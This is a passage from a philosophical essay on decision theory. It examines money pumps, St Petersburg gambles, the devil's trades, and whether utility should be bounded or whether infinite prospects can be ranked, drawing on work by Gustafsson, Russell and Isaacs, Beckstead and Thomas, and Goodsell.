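Meacham is right about the excuse, but his objection doesn't affect the point about packages, which doesn't depend on what Eve would do if she could bind herself. His alternative also fails to distinguish endless improvement from a cycle. If people may stick to a plan when they would now prefer to abandon it, Eve can stop after ten pieces and Ruth can keep house A. Gustafsson, who thinks that only the future matters to a rational choice, would forbid both. A defender of money pumps who agrees with him about planning needs to find some other difference between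 Eve and Ruth.

### Three trades against infinitely many

One difference is the number of trades needed. A dealer can bring Ruth back to her starting point, poorer than before, in only three trades. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz showed that he can do this even if she looks ahead. But Eve is better off after every finite number of pieces. If Satan stopped after offering the tenth, she would have almost the whole apple and still live in the Garden.

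Defenders of money pumps need to explain why infinite trading is a worse test of a person's preferences than finite trading. It isn't enough to say that nobody can complete infinitely many trades. They don't care whether Ruth will ever meet a dealer, so they can't dismiss Eve's case just because she will never meet Satan.

Suppose that Ruth starts with A, has complete and transitive preferences, and knows that she will receive a certain finite series of offers. She reasons backwards from the last one. If she has refused all the others, she can refuse the last one too and keep A, so she gets something at least as good as A. At the offer before that, she can refuse and be sure of this result, so whatever she chooses there must also lead to something at least as good as A. The same reasoning applies to each earlier offer, back to the first. She therefore never ends with A−, the poorer version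 of A.

Each step uses transitivity. With cyclic preferences, Ruth can choose something better at every step and still end with A−. An infinite series has no last offer from which to reason backwards, and even a person with transitive preferences can end up with a bad outcome. Only a finite money pump, then, reveals a fault that transitive preferences don't have. Defenders of the original argument against cycles can therefore limit it to finite series without being arbitrary, so Eve's misfortune doesn't undermine it.

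Gustafsson tries to show that rational people can escape infinite money pumps as well. In his example, an exploiter offers a person more and more money, so that she moves from A to A+, then to A++ and so on. If she refuses an offer, the series ends and she keeps what she has. If she accepts every offer, she must return all the money and pay a little extra, which leaves her with A−.

Suppose rationality required her to accept every offer. At the first offer, she would foresee that accepting leads to A−, while refusing leaves her with A. She should therefore refuse, which contradicts the supposition, so rationality can't require her to accept every offer. Gustafsson adds that it can't permit her to do so either, if it is irrational to choose an option that might rationally lead to something worse than any rational outcome of the alternative.

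Gustafsson notes that Arntzenius and colleagues claim the opposite about such cases, and that his proof doesn't assume that people can bind themselves or influence their later choices. But the proof doesn't apply to Satan's apple, because refusing a piece doesn't end the offers. Suppose that rationality requires Eve to take every piece. She ends with −999 if she takes the first piece, and with −999.5 if she refuses it and then takes all the others, as rationality would still require. Taking the first piece is better, so the requirement doesn't lead to a contradiction.

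Chance also affects the two cases in opposite ways. If the person in Gustafsson's example has an independent 1% chance of refusing each offer, she will eventually stop with probability 1, and her chance of accepting a thousand offers in a row is only about one in 23,000. With the apple, even a tiny fixed chance of taking each piece leads to expulsion. Gustafsson's reply therefore works for a series that a person can end by refusing once, but not for one that continues whatever she does.

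Wherever the person in his example stops, she gives up a larger sum that she could have had for certain. Gustafsson denies that this shows irrationality. He says a money-pump argument should fault people for paying for what they could have kept for free, not for missing a further gain. Someone might object that a person's starting point is not special, and that missing a gain of 100 is worse than losing 1. But when there is no best option, nobody can avoid missing some gain, so it is unreasonable to blame a person for that alone. She can, however, avoid paying for A by refusing the first offer.

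Eve can also avoid expulsion by refusing every piece, but if her choices don't influence one another, each refusal makes her a little worse off. Bales's *Bad Apples and Broken Ladders* defends causal decision theory, the view that people should judge an act by what it causes, against arguments from cases like this. Causal reasoning leads Eve to take each piece. If this reasoning is sound, she made no mistake at any point, even though her choices together were disastrous.

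Gustafsson's money-pump arguments assume that if a person with rational beliefs and preferences makes an irrational series of choices, at least one of those choices is irrational. Bacon's *A paradox for supertask decision makers* (2011) gives reason to doubt this when the series is infinite. It describes games in which a person can make any one of the choices rationally but can't make all of them rationally, even though the choices are independent. Gustafsson's assumption may still hold for finite series, which is all that the money pump against cycles requires.

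However, even a finite number of trades can be unsafe for someone who wants unlimited goods. Arntzenius and colleagues describe two lottery tickets, A and B, whose possible prizes are 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on without limit, measured in units of utility. The chances of the larger prizes fall so slowly that ticket A has an infinite expected value. If A's prize is 1, B's is 2. Otherwise, B's prize has a 3/7 chance of being twice A's and a 4/7 chance of being half of A's.

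If A pays 8, for example, B pays 16 × 3/7 + 4 × 4/7 on average, which is about 9.1. Whatever A pays, B is worth more on average, so Ruth gives up A and 0.01 in exchange for B. But whatever B pays, A is also worth more on average, so she pays another 0.01 to swap back. After two trades she has ticket A again and is 0.02 poorer. This relies on infinitely many possible prizes, not infinitely many trades, so limiting the number of trades doesn't protect her.

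## How unbounded goods produce a cycle under risk

The two lottery tickets could trap Ruth in only two trades because their prizes had no upper limit. The best-known lottery of this kind is the St Petersburg gamble. If Ruth's utility is unbounded, a few plausible principles about risk imply that she should prefer one such gamble to another and also prefer the second to the first.

### The St Petersburg gamble

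In prospect X, somebody tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If the first heads comes on toss n, Ruth receives 2ⁿ units of utility. She has a 1/2 chance of 2 units, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8 and so on.

The original gamble is less troublesome because it paid money. If Ruth's utility is the logarithm of the money she receives, a ticket paying 2ⁿ dollars is worth only $4 to her. But if her utility is unbounded, the dealer can always raise the prizes until they are worth 2, 4, 8 and so on in utility. Beckstead and Thomas trace this observation back at least to Karl Menger in 1934 in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (2023).

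Each possible result adds 1 to the expected utility of X (2 × 1/2, 4 × 1/4 and so on), so the total is infinite. It isn't obvious how to compare an infinite expectation with anything else. Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, avoid this difficulty with an argument from Alan Hájek and Harris Nover. The argument involves a short version of X that pays nothing if the first n tosses are all tails. The short version has finitely many outcomes and an expected utility of n. X always pays at least as much as the short version, and sometimes more, so X is better than a guaranteed n units. Since n can be any whole number, X is better than any finite amount.

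Ruth would therefore give up a guaranteed million units for X, although X yields more than a million only if the first 19 tosses are all tails, a 1 in 524,288 chance.

Oddly, Ruth prefers X to every result it could have, since X always pays a finite amount (the chance that the coin never lands heads is zero). Saying that X is worth an infinite amount doesn't help because, as Russell and Isaacs point out, if she owned something better than every finite amount, she would do better to keep it than to swap it for X's finite payout. Anything she offers for a ticket, unless it is another gamble, is therefore either too little or too much.

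### Two gambles that are each better than the other

Let Y be the same gamble on a separate coin, but with every prize reduced by 1, so that it pays 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on.

1. Y is better than every possible outcome of X. A short version of Y that stops after n tosses has an expected utility of slightly more than n − 1, so Y is also better than any finite amount.
2. Outcome dominance is the principle that a prospect preferred to every possible outcome of another is preferred to that other prospect. It gives Y ≻ X.
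3. Let X′ be a gamble on Y's coin that pays 2ⁿ. However that coin lands, X′ pays 1 more than Y, so X′ ≻ Y.
4. X and X′ offer the same prizes with the same chances, so X ~ X′, and therefore X ≻ Y.

So Y ≻ X ≻ Y. The derivation has six premises:

- Ruth can rank prospects that have infinitely many possible outcomes.
- Her utility is unbounded, and she ranks prospects with finitely many outcomes by their expected utility.
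- She prefers one prospect to another if it pays at least as much however things turn out, and might pay more (statewise dominance).
- She is indifferent between prospects that offer the same prizes with the same chances.
- Her preferences are transitive, and so is her indifference.
- She accepts outcome dominance.

This cycle is worse than a cycle among three houses. Someone could prefer house A to B, B to C and C to A, but nobody can strictly prefer each of two prospects to the other, so no possible set of preferences satisfies all six premises.

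Giving up transitivity is not enough to avoid the cycle. If Ruth still prefers both X and Y to every fixed amount of utility, outcome dominance gives both Y ≻ X and X ≻ Y without a chain of comparisons. She would also have to give up either outcome dominance or her preference for X over every fixed amount.

Maximising expected utility doesn't create the cycle by itself, because both gambles have infinite expected utility and so the rule doesn't rank one above the other. But this failure to rank gambles is hard to accept. Beckstead and Thomas mention Mark Colyvan's "Petrograd" gamble, which always yields one unit more than X on the same coin tosses. It is presumably better than X, although its expected utility is also infinite.

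### Paying to play again

Suppose Ruth owns X, and the first heads comes on toss 4, so she is due 16 units. Before she collects them, a dealer offers her Y in exchange. She accepts, because she prefers Y to any finite amount, and she would have made the same trade whatever X had paid. So she can foresee before the first toss that she will exchange X for Y, a gamble with the same chances and lower prizes.

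When Y pays, the dealer can repeat the offer, charging her another unit to play again. After ten exchanges, she holds a ticket that pays 2ⁿ − 10, which is a loss unless the next three tosses are all tails. If she always plays again, she never collects anything.

The dealer has worsened Ruth's chances, but she might still be lucky with the new coin and end up with more than X would have paid her. Russell and Isaacs describe a version in which she is certain to lose. Ruth owns a St Petersburg ticket, A. A stranger in another town owns a similar ticket, B, on a separate coin, and offers B and 100 units in exchange for A. The journey costs 50. She prefers B plus a net gain of 50 to A, so she sets off. When she arrives, she learns that B has paid 16. She now prefers A to the 116 on offer, so she goes home with A, having lost 50. The same would have happened whatever B had paid.

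If Ruth looks ahead, she stays at home. But Russell and Isaacs describe another case that applies to people who look ahead. This time the stranger plans to visit her, tell her what A has paid out, and then offer her B in exchange for A and 100 units. She can pay 50 units to keep him away.

| Ruth's plan | What she gets |
|---|---|
| Pay to keep him away | A − 50 |
| Let him come, then swap | B − 100 |
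| Let him come, then refuse to swap | A |

The last plan is the best, but she knows she wouldn't carry it out. Once she hears what A has paid, she will prefer B − 100 to that sum, however large it is. If she lets him come, she will therefore end up with B − 100, which is worse than A − 50, so she pays him to stay away. She has paid 50 to avoid free information, and however the coins land, she has 50 less than if she had let him come and refused to swap.

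The two excuses that Arntzenius and colleagues made for Eve don't fit Ruth well. Eve had infinitely many decisions to make and could improve on every plan, whereas Ruth has at most two decisions, and one available plan would leave her better off than the one she follows, however the coins land. She could still say that she suffers only because she can't bind herself, but, as with Eve, that would also excuse cyclic preferences.

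Even a few offers can harm Ruth here, although her preferences are transitive, because what she learns between the offers always reverses her preference. Reasoning backwards from the last offer protected her when she had complete and transitive preferences over the houses, but that reasoning assumed that she would rank the options in the same way at every offer.

Russell and Isaacs trace the problem to a principle about information. Under this principle, if Ruth would like one prospect at least as much as another whatever the answer to some question, and would like it more for some answers, then she should prefer it before she knows the answer. For questions with finitely many possible answers, this is the sure-thing principle, which is central to Savage's version of expected utility theory. Ruth violates the general principle for a question with infinitely many possible answers, because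 she prefers B given any result of A, and A given any result of B.

They argue that the usual reasons for the finite principle, such as not paying to avoid information, apply equally to the infinite one. This is persuasive, since many everyday questions have no finite list of possible answers. But they say they are unsure what to think, because a person who would always accept a small enough risk in exchange for a long enough life seems sensible.

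### Improving every part of a lottery without changing it

A similar contradiction arises even without assuming expected utility. Suppose there is an endless series of outcomes above some baseline, each more than twice as good as the one before, in the sense that Ruth prefers an even chance of the better outcome or the baseline to the worse outcome for certain. For convenience, give the baseline a value of 0 and the outcomes above it values of 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on.

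Lottery L has a 1/2 chance of 0, a 1/4 chance of 1, a 1/8 chance of 3 and so on up the ladder. A second lottery replaces each of these prizes with something better.

| Chance | Prize in L | Replacement | Average value of the replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0 | Even chance of 0 or 1 | 0.5 |
| 1/4 | 1 | Even chance of 0 or 3 | 1.5 |
| 1/8 | 3 | Even chance of 0 or 9 | 4.5 |
| 1/16 | 9 | Even chance of 0 or 27 | 13.5 |

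In the new lottery, the chance of winning 1 is half of 1/2, or 1/4. The chance of winning 3 is half of 1/4, or 1/8, and so on. The chances of 0 are 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, which add up to 1/2. These are the same chances as in L, so Ruth has improved every part of the lottery and still has the lottery she started with.

If improving every part of a lottery always improves the whole, she must prefer L to itself, which is impossible. Besides this principle and the ladder, the argument requires only that she can rank lotteries like L and that a lottery is just a list of outcomes and their chances. Her preferences don't have to be complete or transitive, and she doesn't need a utility function.

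Ruth could reply that all lotteries like L are equally good, so improving every part sometimes leaves the whole no better. She might then keep the weaker principle that replacing parts with others at least as good never makes the whole worse. But this conflicts with another attractive principle, that if a prize is better than nothing, having it for certain is better than having only a chance of it.

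A lottery M on the same ladder shows why. Each prize in M is two-thirds as likely as the one before it. Making two changes to M, neither of which can improve it, gives lottery N. The table shows the four lowest prizes.

| Prize | Chance in M | After replacing the prize of 1 with 0 | Chance in N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 55.6% | 11.1% |
| 1 | 22.2% | 0% | 29.6% |
| 3 | 14.8% | 14.8% | 19.8% |
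| 9 | 9.9% | 9.9% | 13.2% |

Once the prize of 1 is gone, Ruth matches each remaining prize with an equal chance of 0 and exchanges the pair for the next prize down. For example, a 14.8% chance of 3 and a 14.8% chance of 0 become a 29.6% chance of 1. The exchange can't be an improvement, because she prefers an even chance of 3 or 0 to a certain 1. So by the weaker principle and transitivity, M is at least as good as N. But M is the same as a 75% chance of N and a 25% chance of nothing, so she must think that a 75% chance of N is at least as good as N for certain.

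The contradiction becomes simpler if there are also bad outcomes without limit. Suppose Ruth has a 1/2 chance of gaining 1, a 1/4 chance of losing 3, a 1/8 chance of gaining 9, a 1/16 chance of losing 27 and so on. Multiplying each outcome by its chance gives contributions of about:

+0.5, −0.75, +1.13, −1.69, +2.53, −3.80, ...

If she pairs up the contributions from the beginning, every pair has a negative total, so each part of the gamble is worse than nothing. But if she sets the first contribution aside and pairs up the rest, each part is better than nothing. So if a gamble is worse than nothing whenever all its parts are, and better than nothing whenever all its parts are, this gamble is both better and worse than nothing.

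This version compares the parts of the gamble only with nothing, so its principle is harder to reject. A person can accept that a gamble gets no better when every part improves slightly. It is much stranger to divide a gamble into parts, judge every part worse than nothing, and still not think the whole gamble is worse than nothing. Calling the gamble "infinite" doesn't help either, because the calculation gives no more reason to call it positive infinity than negative infinity.

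If each outcome is exactly twice as large as the one before, in the opposite direction, the contributions are +1/2, −1/2, +1/2, −1/2 and so on. If Ruth pairs them from the beginning, every part of the gamble is worth nothing. If she sets the first aside and pairs the rest, she is left with a chance of a gain and other parts that are all worth nothing. She then can't even hold that a gamble is worth nothing if every part of it is worth nothing.

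### Unlimited numbers of people

People who care about total welfare face the same problem if there is no limit to how many people there could be. A limit set by physics would help only if they were certain of it. Suppose Ruth thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that there is no such limit, and that in that case the future will contain 2ⁿ happy people with probability 1/2ⁿ, for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Her expected number of happy people is then infinite, because a millionth of an infinite expectation is still infinite.

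Someone who is unsure of the limit can still have a finite expectation. If the chance of 2ⁿ people is 3/4ⁿ, there is no largest possible population, but the expected population is only 3. The expectation is infinite only if the chances fall slowly enough as the numbers grow. But if Ruth gives any chance above zero to even one theory on which they do, her whole expectation is infinite.

The philosopher Zachary Goodsell found that such cases also cause trouble for people who don't calculate expected totals. The trouble comes from caring about both each person's prospects and how many people there are. Suppose all possible lives are equally good, and a coin determines who exists. For each whole number k, there is a group of 2ᵏ + 2 possible people.

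- Under plan B, all of group k exist if the first heads comes on toss k.
- Under plan A, two members of group k exist if the first heads comes on toss k, and the other 2ᵏ exist if it comes later.

The chance that the first heads comes on toss k is 1/2ᵏ, and so is the chance that it comes later. Everyone therefore has the same chance of existing under both plans. But plan B always produces two more people.

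| First heads | People under plan A | People under plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Toss 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Toss 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Toss 3 | 8 | 10 |
| Toss 4 | 16 | 18 |

If extra happy people make the world better, and it doesn't matter who they are, plan B has a better result however the coin lands. But if two plans are equally good whenever they give every possible person the same prospects, A and B are equally good. Both ideas are common reasons for caring about total welfare. They can't conflict in this way when the expected population is finite, because if each possible person is equally likely to exist under both plans, the expected population is the same.

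Russell, in *On two arguments for fanaticism*, proves a related result that doesn't mention each person's prospects. The idea that we can ignore whatever our choice doesn't affect, such as the welfare of ancient Egyptians, conflicts with two others. One is that a large enough gain far away can make up for a loss nearby. The other is that a prospect is better if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value, and a better chance of reaching some.

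These results weaken the case for concern for total welfare, because people often defend it by appealing to the same principles in simpler cases. They don't refute it, since other views about welfare also have to give up one of the principles.

### The devil's trades

All these contradictions involve prospects with infinitely many possible outcomes, but Beckstead and Thomas describe a paradox that needs only finitely many in each prospect. Ruth is on her deathbed, with no afterlife to come, and God gives her a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket for ten years that works with probability 0.999. She accepts, and he offers her 100 years with probability 0.999², then 1,000 years with probability 0.999³, and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and her chance of getting them by 0.999.

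| Trades | Years of happy life if the ticket works | Chance that it works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Certain |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 693 | 10⁶⁹³ | About 50% |
| 5,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ | About 1 in 150 |
| 10,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | About 1 in 22,000 |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | About 2 × 10⁻²² |

Every trade seemed excellent, but after 50,000 of them she has given up a certain year of life and will almost certainly die that night. Her chance of living one more day is about one in 5 × 10²¹.

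If Ruth's utility is proportional to the number of years, she should take all the trades. Each trade multiplies her expected utility by 9.99, even after accounting for the falling chance.

If her utility is bounded, she may stop much earlier. Suppose y years have a utility of y/(y + 1), which never reaches 1. She then stops after the third trade, refusing to exchange a 99.7% chance of 1,000 years for a 99.6% chance of 10,000. The utility of 1,000 years is already so close to 1 that 9,000 more years can't make up for the extra risk.

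Or she may think that every trade is an improvement, but that the certain year is better than the last ticket. Her preferences then form a cycle of 50,001 prospects. The devil could trade her back the one-year ticket for the last one and a small fee, and begin again.

Beckstead and Thomas show that, whatever the exact numbers, every theory must be reckless, timid or non-transitive. They call a theory reckless if, for any certain prize and any tiny chance, it prefers that chance of some sufficiently large prize to the certain one. This is almost the same as what Russell calls fanaticism. A theory is timid if in some cases no increase in the prize, however large, makes up for an arbitrarily slight fall in the chance of winning it.

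The proof follows the devil's trades, starting from any prize that is certain. If the theory isn't timid, a large enough increase in the prize always makes up for a slight enough cut in the chance of winning it. Repeating such trades can bring the chance down to any level above zero. If the theory is also transitive, the last prospect is better than the certain prize, which makes the theory reckless.

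Finitely many slight cuts are enough to lower the chance to the target. The cuts don't have to keep shrinking, so that the chance falls from 3/4 to 5/8 to 9/16 and so on without ever reaching 1/2. Once the chance is close enough to 1/2, one slight cut can bring it to exactly 1/2, and another can take it lower. No other level can stop the cuts from reaching the target either, because the chances from the target to 1, including both ends, form a compact set. As in Bergstrom's theorem, compactness reduces an infinite problem to a finite one.

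The argument resembles those about the self-torturer and the hangnail, in which many small improvements seem to lead to something terrible. Beckstead and Thomas think their argument has an advantage because the mathematics of probability is well established and there is no natural boundary between high and low chances. It is harder to say that one pain is exactly a thousandth less intense than another. But intuitions about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years are no more trustworthy than intuitions about nine billion years of a hangnail.

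### When infinitely many outcomes are necessary

The cycle between X and Y requires infinitely many possible prizes. Suppose the dealer can't pay more than 2¹⁰⁰ units, so he pays that amount whenever the first heads comes on toss 100 or later. The expected utility of X is then only 101. Ruth prefers 128 units for certain to X, so X is no longer better than each of its outcomes, and outcome dominance no longer ranks Y above X. The same holds for any other limit, however large.

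The devil's trades need only finitely many outcomes. Each ticket has two possible results, and a list of 50,000 trades involves 50,002 altogether, counting immediate death. Ruth could take every trade even if her utility were bounded. Each trade improves her expected utility if she values the longer life at least 1.0011 times as much as the shorter one, and a bound of 10²⁴ times the utility of one year allows 50,000 such increases.

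If the devil can keep offering trades forever, a limit does stop her. Without a limit, she always prefers another trade, and if she never stops, her chance of living another day falls towards zero. She then faces the same problem as with the wine.

If Ruth avoids the long finite cycle by being reckless, she faces the infinite problem again. Beckstead and Thomas show this by building a gamble like X, assuming only that she is reckless, not that she maximises expected utility. Because she is reckless, for any prize x₀ there is a prize x₁ such that she prefers a 1/2 chance of x₁ to a certain x₀. Likewise, she prefers a 1/4 chance of some prize x₂ to a certain x₁, a 1/8 chance of some prize x₃ to a certain x₂, and so on.

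A single gamble can combine these chances, with a 1/2 chance of x₁, a 1/4 chance of x₂, a 1/8 chance of x₃ and so on. This gamble is at least as good as a 1/4 chance of x₂ and nothing otherwise, which is better than x₁ for certain. It is also at least as good as a 1/8 chance of x₃ and nothing otherwise, which is better than x₂ for certain. In the same way, the gamble is better than every prize it could give, so outcome dominance implies that it is better than itself.

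So if Ruth is reckless and her preferences over such gambles are transitive, she must reject either outcome dominance or the principle that one prospect is at least as good as another if it turns out at least as well whatever happens. Beckstead and Thomas find both principles compelling, especially the second.

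## What each escape from the risk cycle costs

The cycle between the St Petersburg gambles X and Y depends on six premises, so Ruth can escape it by giving one up. Few people would give up the premise that a gamble is better if it pays more however things turn out. Most of the debate is about whether her utility has a limit, whether she has to rank gambles like X at all, and whether outcome dominance holds for gambles with infinitely many possible prizes.

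### Putting a limit on utility

Suppose Ruth's cardinal utility for n healthy years is u(n) = 1 − 1/2ⁿ. One year scores 1/2, two years score 3/4 and ten years score 1,023/1,024. Each year adds half as much as the one before. Like 1 − 1/n, this utility is bounded, but she still has no best state.

The dealer then can't offer her prizes worth 2, 4, 8 and so on in utility. He could instead offer her that many years, with one year less in Y.

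| Prospect | Heads first on toss 1 | Toss 2 | Toss 3 | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 years | 4 years | 8 years | 0.859 |
| Y | 1 year | 3 years | 7 years | 0.718 |
| Three years for certain | 3 years | 3 years | 3 years | 0.875 |

Ruth prefers X to Y and has no reason to reverse that preference, because Y is worse than even the smallest prize in X (two years, which score 0.75). No other gamble can restart the cycle. If utility has a limit, every gamble's expected utility is a finite average of the utilities of its possible outcomes. An average can't be higher than every number in it, so no gamble is better than every one of its outcomes.

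The axioms for rational preference that Leonard Savage published in 1954 also require Ruth's utility to be bounded. One of them, P7, says roughly that the value of a prospect must lie between the values of its possible outcomes. Goodsell notes in *Unbounded Utility* (2023) that the St Petersburg gamble violates P7, as Savage recognised. Ruth can't satisfy P7 by declining to rank the gamble, because Savage's theory requires her to rank every way of assigning outcomes to the possible states of the world.

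*Unbounded utility functions and precommitment* calls these axioms "fairly weak". But P7 plays almost the same role as outcome dominance, so anyone who doubts outcome dominance for infinite gambles will doubt P7 too. The axioms also don't determine how high the limit is.

The limit makes Ruth almost indifferent to further gains once her life is good enough. If she is sure of ten years, all the years she could add are worth less than 1/1,000 in total, so she wouldn't accept a one-in-a-thousand risk of dying today in exchange for a billion more years. If she is sure of 20 years, she wouldn't accept even a one-in-a-million risk.

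A slower rise only postpones this. If her distance from the limit halves every thousand years instead of every year, she reaches the same two points at 10,000 and 20,000 years. Whatever the limit, there is a point beyond which no further gain is worth a one-in-a-million risk.

Vann McGee devised the Dutch book against unbounded utility, but he found it hard to believe that utility has a limit. If it did, he pointed out, there would be a date so distant that Ruth should give up a thousand years of happiness starting then in exchange for a chocolate bar today. Russell and Isaacs observe that this assumes the bar adds the same utility whatever her future is like. Goodsell gives a version without that assumption, in which a coin toss determines how many people there are.

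| Option | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Chocolate | One happy person, who gets an extra chocolate bar | n people live happily and 99n die as babies |
| No chocolate | One happy person, who gets no bar | All 100n people live happily |

If happy lives can add only a limited amount of utility and n is large enough, the other 99n lives add less than a chocolate bar does, so the first option is better. Goodsell finds this ridiculous, because choosing the first option gives up a chance of saving 99n lives for an equal chance of a chocolate bar.

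People judge large numbers badly. Russell and Isaacs cite an experiment in which one group would pay no more to save 20,000 birds than another would pay to save 2,000. They use it to discredit a common argument for a limit, the intuition that nobody should give up a lot for a tiny chance of a huge reward. The experiment is weaker evidence against Goodsell's example, because we don't need to picture 99n lives to see that they matter more than a chocolate bar.

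A limit can also make irrelevant facts matter. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) argues that people who refuse tiny chances of vast value must let their rankings depend on remote events that their choice doesn't affect, even events in ancient Egypt. Suppose y million happy lives have a utility of y/(y + 1), and Ruth can either save one million people for certain or take an even chance of saving four million.

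| Other happy people, past and present | Save one million for certain | Even chance of saving four million |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.500 | 0.400 |
| Ten million | 0.917 | 0.921 |

She should choose the certain rescue if nobody else ever lived happily, and the gamble if ten million ancient Egyptians did. The function 1 − 1/2ʸ avoids this dependence on the Egyptians, because adding them shrinks all the gaps between outcomes in the same proportion. But if miserable lives count as negative, that function has no lower limit (ten million of them score −1,023), and the original problem returns for a gamble with worse and worse outcomes. Under any utility function with both an upper and a lower limit, some choices depend on the Egyptians.

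### Considering only gambles with a finite expectation

Ruth could instead keep an unlimited utility, such as u(n) = n, and consider only prospects with a finite expected utility. She can rank these by expected utility, and outcome dominance, transitivity and the other principles all hold among them. She would still take all 50,000 of the devil's trades, since each ticket has only two possible results, but she would never face the cycle between X and Y.

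Combining finitely many of these prospects never produces a forbidden one. If one has an expected utility of 10 and another 1,000, tossing a coin to decide between them has an expected utility of 505. This is enough for von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, which requires only finite mixtures. But an infinite mixture can produce a forbidden prospect. Guaranteed prizes of 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on each have a finite expectation, but if Ruth mixes them with chances of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, the result is X.

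She needs a reason for leaving such mixtures out. Richard Jeffrey argued that anyone who offers the St Petersburg game is a liar, because nobody has an unlimited bank. Goodsell replies that Ruth doesn't have to be certain that the dealer will pay. Suppose she trusts him less as the prizes grow, and gives him a 1/n chance of honouring the prize for toss n. Her expected utility is then 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ..., which still grows without limit. If the chance is 1/n², the total is only about 1.64. Jeffrey therefore has to show that her trust falls quickly enough, which doesn't follow from banks being finite.

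Goodsell adds that the number of happy lives is a physical quantity, like the total mass of gold in the universe. Making decision theory easier is not a good reason to conclude that the expected mass of gold is finite.

Frank Hong and Martin Smith offer a different reason. They hold that whatever a person knows has probability 1, and that she always knows some upper and lower limit on how things could turn out. Ruth might know, for example, that a fair coin won't land tails 100 times in a row. That result would then have probability exactly zero, and X would have finitely many possible prizes.

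Goodsell objects that Ruth would still become more certain of this after seeing the coin land heads on the third toss, which is hard to explain if she was already as certain as possible. He also asks what she knows about where a dart will land on a board. Either she is certain that it will hit one of finitely many points, which seems absurd, or infinitely many separate regions have some chance of being hit. If the prize for each region is 1 divided by its chance of being hit, each region adds 1 to the expected utility, so the total is infinite.

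Some expectations are undefined rather than infinite. In the Pasadena game, which Harris Nover and Alan Hájek introduced in *Vexing expectations* (2004), the prize for heads first on toss n is 2ⁿ/n, but it is a loss when n is even. The prizes contribute

1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + ...

The sum of the contributions approaches 0.69 when we add them in this order. If we take two losses after every gain instead, the sum approaches 0.35, and other orders can give any total we like. Nover and Hájek reject attempts to avoid the problem by limiting utility or by allowing only finitely many possibilities.

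In *The unexpected value of the future*, Wilkinson argues that our evidence about humanity's future plausibly supports a probability distribution with an undefined expectation. If so, someone who cares about the total value of the future and considers only prospects with finite expectations can't rank any of her real options.

Ruth may reasonably use a theory that covers only some gambles, but she can't make the others impossible by leaving them out. Giving X a probability of zero because she doesn't know how to rank it would be wishful thinking. Arntzenius and colleagues describe banning infinite cases or unbounded utility as a "craven line of retreat", which they would consider only as a last resort. Physics could give her a proper reason to rule out such cases if she were certain that only finitely many states are possible. But then her utility would also have a maximum, so she couldn't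 use this reason to defend unlimited goods.

### Countable Independence

Russell and Isaacs derive a restriction on utility from Countable Independence, which extends von Neumann and Morgenstern's Independence axiom from lotteries with finitely many parts to lotteries with infinitely many. Under both principles, if Ruth replaces each part of a lottery with something at least as good, the new lottery must be at least as good as the old one. It must be better if any replacement with a chance above zero is better than the part it replaced.

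X violates it. Ruth prefers X to each of its prizes, so replacing every prize with a ticket for X should improve the lottery. But the new lottery always gives a ticket for X, so it is the same as X and can't be better.

Russell and Isaacs also want every prospect to have a value that some outcome could have. A bet that pays a dollar if a die lands on six may be worth a sixth of a dollar, and a coin with that value could exist even though none does. X fails this test because any certain outcome is worth either less or more than X, and inventing new kinds of numbers doesn't help.

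This demand turns out to be equivalent to Countable Independence. For complete and transitive preferences, Russell and Isaacs show that all four of these conditions stand or fall together:

- The preferences satisfy Countable Independence.
- Every prospect has a value that some outcome could have.
- The preferences satisfy ordinary Independence, and no infinite series of prospects at least doubles in value at every step, measured from a fixed baseline.
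- We can represent each outcome by a list of numbers between −1 and 1, average the lists for each prospect, and rank the averages in dictionary order.

The last condition allows some outcomes to be infinitely better than others. Russell and Isaacs describe Maggie, who can go to the aquarium, go to the park or stay at home. For her, the aquarium is infinitely better than the park. We can represent the aquarium by (1, 0), the park by (0, 1) and home by (0, 0). A one-in-a-billion chance of the aquarium, and otherwise staying at home, then averages (0.000000001, 0). This beats a certain visit to the park because its first number is higher. Assigning a single number to each outcome could not represent her preferences. Yet her preferences contain no St Petersburg gamble, since neither number can go above 1 and so neither can keep doubling.

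The lists may be infinitely long, but each must have a first entry. Ruth could therefore care infinitely more about today's happiness than tomorrow's, infinitely more about tomorrow's than the next day's, and so on forever. But she could not have the reverse priorities, with every day infinitely more important than the day before. Russell and Isaacs admit that they find this asymmetry surprising and can't support it by intuition.

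The theorem allows endless improvement. Ruth's utility for n years could be 1 − 1/2ⁿ, which is a list with one entry, so she can satisfy Countable Independence and still always prefer another year. But she can't rank an endless series of states so that each is at least twice as good as the last.

### Infinite utility and unlimited utility

Russell and Isaacs conclude that infinite value itself is harmless, and that James Joyce's 1999 argument against it refutes only a crude way of measuring it. Joyce argued that a person with unbounded utility must value some gamble infinitely, and that infinite values conflict with dominance. They do conflict if there is only one infinite value, because a certainty of something infinitely good would then have the same value as a half chance of it, although the certainty is clearly better. Maggie's pairs distinguish the two, since a certain visit to the aquarium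 scores (1, 0) and a half chance of one scores (0.5, 0).

*Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization*, by Daniel Lehmann, makes a similar distinction using a medical example. A patient will die within weeks unless she has an operation, which will either give her a long and happy life or kill her at once. If the long life is infinitely better than a few weeks, she should have the operation no matter how small its chance of success. Lehmann doesn't think everyone must take this view, but he doesn't consider it irrational.

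The economist Robert Aumann objected that if utility were unbounded, some prize would be so good that a person should give up a long and happy life for a tiny chance of it. Lehmann replies that this objection doesn't apply to the patient, because her long life can be infinitely better than a few weeks and also be the best outcome there is, so nobody can offer her a better prize.

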